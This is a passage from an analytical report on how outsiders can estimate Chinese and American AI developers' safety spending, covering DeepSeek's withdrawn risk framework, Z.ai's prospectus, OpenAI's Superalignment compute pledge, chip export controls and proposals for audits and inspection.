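DeepSeek then briefly published a safety framework. It posted a summary of its policy on systemic risks on the evening of 3 December 2026, and by the next day the document had gone from its website, according to Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which worked from copies that users had saved. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek assigns each unreleased model one of three levels:

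| Level | Capability in a risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Routine assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analysis against "red lines", plus approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | As for L2, plus an adequate safety margin, recorded internally |

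Before DeepSeek releases a model openly, the policy requires it to test the model without the filters used on its own service, the way many users will run it. This is sensible, and many of the Index's criticisms of DeepSeek concern the lack of rules like this.

But the levels are relative to other companies' models. If a rival releases a more dangerous open-weight model, DeepSeek's next model could drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. Going by Concordia AI's results, the August version of V4 Pro would have been L1 and needed no committee approval.

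For the red lines, DeepSeek refers to the framework that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Lab. Concordia AI has also taken a fee to test DeepSeek's model and scored its models on a public platform. Each role is reasonable, but together they make Concordia AI a less independent source on DeepSeek's practices.

A reviewer could have found a framework on DeepSeek's website late on 3 December, but not a day later. DeepSeek's safety work probably changed very little in between. Some developers had worried that the policy meant an end to open releases, but DeepSeek's reason for removing it isn't known. The company may have kept the policy after removing the document, and staff may not have been following the policy even while the document was online.

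### Partial evidence of spending

Some public evidence does put limits on what a company spends on safety, though the limits are loose.

| Evidence | What it limits | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's prospectus and accounts | Rough maximum: total research spending | Some safety costs fall under other headings |
| Alibaba's annual reports | Very high maximum: research across the group | Covers shopping, logistics and much else |
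| Sustainability reports | Existence of committees and policies | Describe activity without showing its cost |
| Named safety staff | Minimum payroll | Job titles can hide safety work or exaggerate it |
| Published research | Minimum research time | Depends on what the company allows staff to publish |
| Delayed releases | Willingness to wait | Delays have other causes, and some cost nothing |

Z.ai's prospectus gives the most detailed financial account of building AI models from any of the three companies. In the first half of 2025 the company earned about $26 million and spent roughly $220 million on research and development, nearly double what it spent on research and development in the same period of 2024. By 2025 all five of its largest suppliers were cloud-computing providers, as ChinaTalk found, so rented computing power must be a large part of its costs.

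Z.ai also stated in the prospectus that it planned to spend about 70% of the money from its share sale, or HK$2.9 billion (roughly $375 million), on research on general-purpose models. It planned to split the rest equally among its platform for selling access to models, partnerships and investments, and general business needs. The plan doesn't list safety separately. The research budget could include it, but an investor can't tell whether Z.ai meant to spend 10% of that budget on safety or nothing.

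As a listed company, Z.ai also has to publish annual and half-yearly accounts, which can be used to update the maximum it could be spending on safety. International accounting standards require a company to state its total research and development expense, but not what the research was for. The total isn't a strict maximum for safety spending, because a company may count lawyers, content moderators and security staff as administrative or operating costs.

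Staff numbers give a rough minimum. Z.ai's survey answer is consistent with as few as ten people working in its Safety Center. If each costs an assumed $150,000 a year, their pay for six months would be $750,000, or about 0.3% of the research spending in the first half of 2025. With total research spending as the maximum, the documents only establish that safety's share of Z.ai's research budget is between 0.3% and 100%, although common sense suggests a much narrower range.

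The uncertainty is larger for Alibaba. Its accounts show product development costs of about 57 billion yuan for the whole group in the year to March 2025. In February 2025 it promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. One per cent of that investment would be more than $500 million, which is more than Z.ai would spend on all its research in a year at the rate of early 2025. So Alibaba could be spending many times more on safety than Z.ai without this being visible in its accounts. Its sustainability reports are more useful for finding out which committees and policies exist than for finding out what they cost.

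DeepSeek publishes no accounts, so the money it has raised only sets an upper limit on its safety spending. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the company's withdrawn policy requires an ethics committee of at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. This is only a small clue about staffing, because one person from each team attending a few meetings a year could meet the requirement. The fee for Concordia AI's assessment is a definite safety expense, but neither side has published the amount.

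Research papers also set a minimum for safety spending, because they take staff time to write. If a paper takes two years of one person's time, the 46 safety papers that the Index counted from Anthropic over 41 months needed about 27 full-time researchers, and Alibaba's four needed between two and three. The estimate for Anthropic is probably much too low, because many safety staff test products or build filters and never publish. For DeepSeek and Z.ai the method gives a minimum of zero, so it can't be used to estimate what they spend.

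Delays can also be evidence of safety spending. Guancha compared DeepSeek's policy with two recent American examples. OpenAI had disclosed that it once paused internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic had postponed training its next model from November to January. A delay like Anthropic's is expensive and harder to fake than a policy document, because it leaves staff and chips partly idle, or at least diverts them, and gives rivals time they can use.

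Z.ai's decision to hold back the weights of GLM-5.4 looks similar but may cost it little. Until Z.ai releases them, anyone who wants the model has to buy access from the company, so the delay could even bring in money.

### American spending is mostly hidden too

It would be easy to suppose that this is a Chinese problem. The best-known promise of safety spending by any AI company shows otherwise.

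In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years. The promise was unusually specific, but outsiders couldn't check it because OpenAI didn't publish the total or report what the team used.

The wording also allowed safety's share to shrink. Suppose a company has 100 chips and reserves 20 of them for safety for four years. If its stock of chips doubles every year, it will have 100, 200, 400 and then 800. The company would keep its promise by giving the safety team 80 chip-years out of 1,500, or about 5%.

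By most accounts, OpenAI didn't keep even that promise. Both leaders of the team left in May 2024, and the company broke the team up. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never got close to the 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

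Outsiders learned this ten months after the announcement, from people who had worked at OpenAI. An assessor who gave the company credit for the promise in 2023 would have been wrong, and no test of its models would have revealed the mistake. The Index has the same limitation. OpenAI and Anthropic gave no headcounts for their safety teams, so their higher grades aren't evidence that they spend a larger share of their resources on safety than Z.ai does.

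They may well spend more in total. Their actual spending is unknown, but they have published far more safety research and described many more tests. That work took people's time, so the minimum they could have spent is higher.

### Do low grades show a chip shortage?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The three companies' low grades could plausibly be a side effect, because managers who are short of chips may give them to the teams that make models more capable and leave safety teams without. OpenAI's Superalignment team apparently lost out in the same way, even though OpenAI had far more chips than DeepSeek.

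The grades are poor evidence for it, though, because most of what the Index measures needs hardly any computing power. On a rough count, eight of the 37 indicators concern work that could need a lot of it: the four safety benchmarks, dangerous-capability evaluations, efforts to draw out a model's full abilities in those evaluations, monitoring of models inside the company, and technical research. Most of the others concern documents (such as whistleblower policies), signatures, company structure and dealings with outsiders.

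Even tests can be cheap. If a model writes 1,000 tokens (the word fragments in which AI services measure text) in reply to each of AIR-Bench's 5,694 requests, the whole test takes about 5.7 million tokens. At $3 per million tokens, a plausible price for a commercial service, that costs about $17. Testing AI agents costs much more, and research that requires training many versions of a model costs more still. A shortage could restrict that work, but it can't explain why a company publishes no test results at all.

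The grades also don't fit well with the idea that scarce chips hold back safety training. If they did, the effect should be visible in the benchmark-heavy Current Harms domain, yet Z.ai and Alibaba got their best grades there. Alibaba, which designs chips and owns a cloud business, scored no higher overall than Z.ai, which rents most of its computing power. Two companies that can buy American chips freely, xAI and Mistral, also failed. Mistral is perhaps the closest comparison for DeepSeek, because it is a fairly small developer that releases open-weight models, and it scored lower than all three Chinese companies.

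None of this shows that the shortage has no effect. Testing the claim properly would take data that nobody outside these companies has:

- **Spending before and after.** The first edition of the Index came out more than two years after the first restrictions, so there are no earlier grades to compare, and grades wouldn't be enough anyway. A researcher would need each company's safety budget, staff time and computing power from before 2022.
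- **Computing power per company.** National estimates are too crude, since Alibaba and Z.ai probably face very different shortages. The figures would have to include rented chips and chips abroad.
- **Comparable companies without a shortage.** Safety's share of spending might have fallen everywhere as competition increased, and only a comparison group would show it.

Suppose such data showed that safety's share of computing power fell from 4% to 2% at a Chinese developer and from 5% to 4% at a similar company with plenty of chips. The Chinese developer's share fell by one percentage point more. If the two shares would have changed by the same amount without the chip shortage, the shortage would account for at most that one-point difference.

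The calculation also depends on what "squeezing" means. If a developer loses half its chips and keeps safety's share at 4%, its safety team has half as many chips as before, but managers haven't favoured capability over safety. A regulator might care more about the safety team's loss of chips, while a critic of the company might care more about how managers divided the chips they had.

### Making effort observable

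The most direct solution would be for each company to report audited safety spending in its accounts, but companies and auditors would first have to agree on what counts. When Z.ai trains a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests in the same run, any split of the computing cost between the two is partly arbitrary. A Chinese developer could also count its political content filters as safety, while an American one would probably leave out similar work on ordinary moderation.

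A company could inflate its reported safety spending by relabelling existing costs. Firms have done this with research spending in China, where the government gives tax cuts to those that spend enough on it. Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, estimated that relabelled expenses made up 24.2% of the research spending firms reported. Relabelling would be easier to spot if companies reported staff, computing power and outside testing separately instead of giving a single total.

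Reported computing power would be harder to manipulate, because developers' systems usually log which jobs run on which chips. An auditor could draw 200 jobs at random from those labelled as safety work and check what they did. If ten were not safety work, the auditor could estimate that about 5% of all the jobs with that label were mislabelled, give or take three percentage points. For Z.ai, the auditor could also compare the company's reported total with its cloud suppliers' invoices. That wouldn't work as well for Alibaba, which is its own cloud supplier.

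Outside testing is the easiest cost to confirm, since the developer and the tester both have the contract. Such testing also seems to be getting more common. In November 2026 Tencent had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before release, Stan reported. If DeepSeek and Concordia AI published the fee for their assessment and the number of days it took, outsiders would have their first firm figure for safety spending at DeepSeek.

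Inspection would reveal the most, because inspectors can read unpublished test results and question staff. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a version of this approach. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies have the power to check their claims. The report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Independent experts are also scarce. One member of the report's writing group has since moved to Anthropic, and an adviser to OpenAI.

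DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba could realistically be inspected by Chinese regulators or by auditors the companies hire, since Californian officials can't easily inspect offices in China. The regulators already receive companies' security assessments and could ask for more. DeepSeek's policy requires it to keep an internal record of the safety margin for its most capable models. An inspector could check that the record exists, that staff made it before the model's release and that the tests support it, then publish a one-page statement without the dangerous details. This would get around the confidentiality that experts blame for the companies' silence.

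Knowing what a company spends on safety still wouldn't show whether its models are safe. A wasteful company would look more careful than an efficient one, and if assessors graded companies on spending, some would waste money to get a better grade. A buyer should therefore give more weight to tests of the model than to the developer's budget. Spending figures would be more useful to a regulator or investor judging whether the developer's safety work is likely to keep up as its models become more capable.
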